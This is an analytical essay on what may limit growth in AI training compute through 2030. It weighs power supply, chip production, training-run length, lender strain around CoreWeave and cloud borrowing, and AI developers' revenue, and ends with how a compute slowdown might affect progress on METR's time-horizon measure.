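Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the increase in power from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold, for a total of roughly 6 gigawatts. The company with the most power could probably gather about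 8 gigawatts across several sites by 2030. Given this narrow margin, Epoch AI expected power to become the first limit, followed by chip production.

Power has so far grown faster than that forecast assumed. AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI projected about 30 in the United States by 2030. The world total had already reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a single site would have enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP during 2029.

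The power available to AI can grow faster than the total supply while AI's share of it is rising. According to a Stanford course page, energy capacity grows 15% a year, and usable compute can grow no faster than its scarcest input. AI computing capacity has grown far faster than 15% a year, partly because AI has taken a rising share of the power available to data centres. That share was only about 8% in North America at the end of 2023, which left a lot of room for growth, but it cannot keep rising indefinitely.

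The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in an interview summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, expects memory and processors to be the limits on growth by 2030. He thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts of power a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. The shortages of memory and packaging in 2025 are evidence for his view, though Microsoft's idle chips are evidence that power is a limit. Suppliers can sometimes expand quickly. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

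Growth from longer training runs will run out even if factories and power stations keep up. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5-fold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

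Training runs have also grown faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year and training compute 4- to 5-fold. A single leading run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity. At those rates, one run would need all of it in about five years, and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Growth in the largest runs will therefore have to slow to roughly the pace of chip production by about 2030, however much investors are willing to pay.

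### Strain among lenders

By autumn 2026 many investors thought money would run short before power or chips did. In October, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that "fear and exasperation" were growing among lenders. In November, Ma (2026) asked in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there is enough capital to pay for everyone's plans.

The most visible trouble was at CoreWeave, which borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out. *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* (龙玥 [Long Yue], 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% on October 14. Bonds it had issued in April were trading below 80 cents on the dollar and yielding over 15%, and the price of insuring its debt implied a better-than-even chance of default within five years. CoreWeave had $104 billion of unfilled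 orders, but its difficulty was the cost of borrowing. One analyst said that a company that borrows at 9% to earn 5% loses value however much it grows.

Larger companies are borrowing too. Long cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the biggest cloud companies will spend $1.2 trillion on capital investment in 2027, more than the $1.1 trillion of cash their operations will bring in. Goldman expects them to borrow at least 35% of that spending, over $400 billion. It warns that expensive credit could delay data centres and reduce chip orders in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's chief executive called capital the industry's biggest constraint.

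Borrowing to build data centres has become more expensive. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) put yields on the safest data-centre bonds at nearly 7% in November, up from below 5% at the start of the year. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. That is hard to reconcile with another Goldman comment in Long's article, which attributes a jump in long-term interest rates to heavy September borrowing by cloud and chip companies. The two may count different kinds of debt, so the 80% fall in borrowing is weaker evidence of a credit shortage than the rise in yields.

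The higher rates hurt the large companies much less than CoreWeave. An extra two percentage points of interest on $400 billion costs $8 billion a year, less than 1% of the planned spending. The immediate danger is to companies that depend on loans and to the projects they were going to build.

Even without a credit crisis, investment is likely to grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Based on that figure and Goldman's, spending would rise by 30% to 56% in 2027, after rising about 80% in 2026. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more performance each year, the capacity installed in 2027 would still be roughly double that installed in 2026.

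### Whether revenue can pay for more growth

The reply to these worries is that AI companies earn enough to pay for the chips, or soon will. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this on Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the plan, much of it before revenue rose sharply.

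About $34.5 billion of that pays for TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this supported debt carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such support, is repaid last and carries 8.5% interest. A further $15.2 billion, which Google supports in a similar way, is for five data centres.

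The case shows that companies can borrow very large sums against future revenue, but mostly when a richer company shares the risk. Broadcom and Google can't support every borrower. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, but that was two months before the trouble at CoreWeave, so the conclusion calls for more caution now.

Anthropic's revenue grew from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, which is more than the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion by February and was about $50 billion at the end of November, but it had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Doubling in nine months is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the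 3-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's spending on compute.

Continued growth in compute looks plausible over the next few years. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that leading developers' revenue was tripling each year. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If both trends continued until 2030, training would take up less than twice its present share of revenue. Leading models would need clusters costing about $200 billion. The cost could be higher, since The Information cites an estimate by NVIDIA's Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, or up to $300 billion for 6 gigawatts.

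But revenue can't keep tripling every year for much longer than that. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn revenue at a rate of roughly $100 billion a year. Four more years of tripling would bring them to $8 trillion, or more than 6% of the world's current output. To earn that much, developers would have to be replacing a large part of the world's paid work by then, which is the first future FutureTech describes. Otherwise revenue growth will slow, and growth in compute spending will slow with it.

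Developers could also expand once without more factories, by outbidding other users of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could grow three- to fivefold this way.

### What would happen to progress if growth slowed

If spending on training stopped rising and compute grew only as fast as chips got cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the rival views would imply very different rates of progress. The table measures progress in doublings of effective compute.

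| Assumption about algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year, before and after | Share of today's pace that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gains do not depend on compute (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 6× and 6× | 63% |
| Gains shrink without larger runs (Cunningham and colleagues' reading of Gundlach's results) | 2.5× and 1.5× | 29% |
| Gains slow in proportion to compute | Any rate, then about a fifth of its doublings | 21% |

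*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by the same proportion.

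They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the present trend suggests.

The result follows largely from the assumption that researchers' labour is never the limit. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model's prediction that, on logarithmic scales, the time horizon should rise with compute along the same straight line for AI models built with different recipes. Two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fitted well, with a single slope explaining 91% of the variation. But other theories also predict a straight line, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

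If AI systems could do the research themselves, as Davidson of Forethought thinks possible, progress might not slow at all. Whitfill and colleagues' model does not allow for this possibility. Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery implies that a slowdown would also leave researchers for longer with chips designed for today's networks, so a method that needed different hardware would be less likely to get it.

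Anson Ho observed that AI systems improved a great deal while training compute barely grew. This seems to count against the view that progress depends on the size of the largest training run, but it does not test the Whitfill model, which counts all of a developer's research compute. Spending on research compute kept rising, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute budget has been growing fourfold a year.
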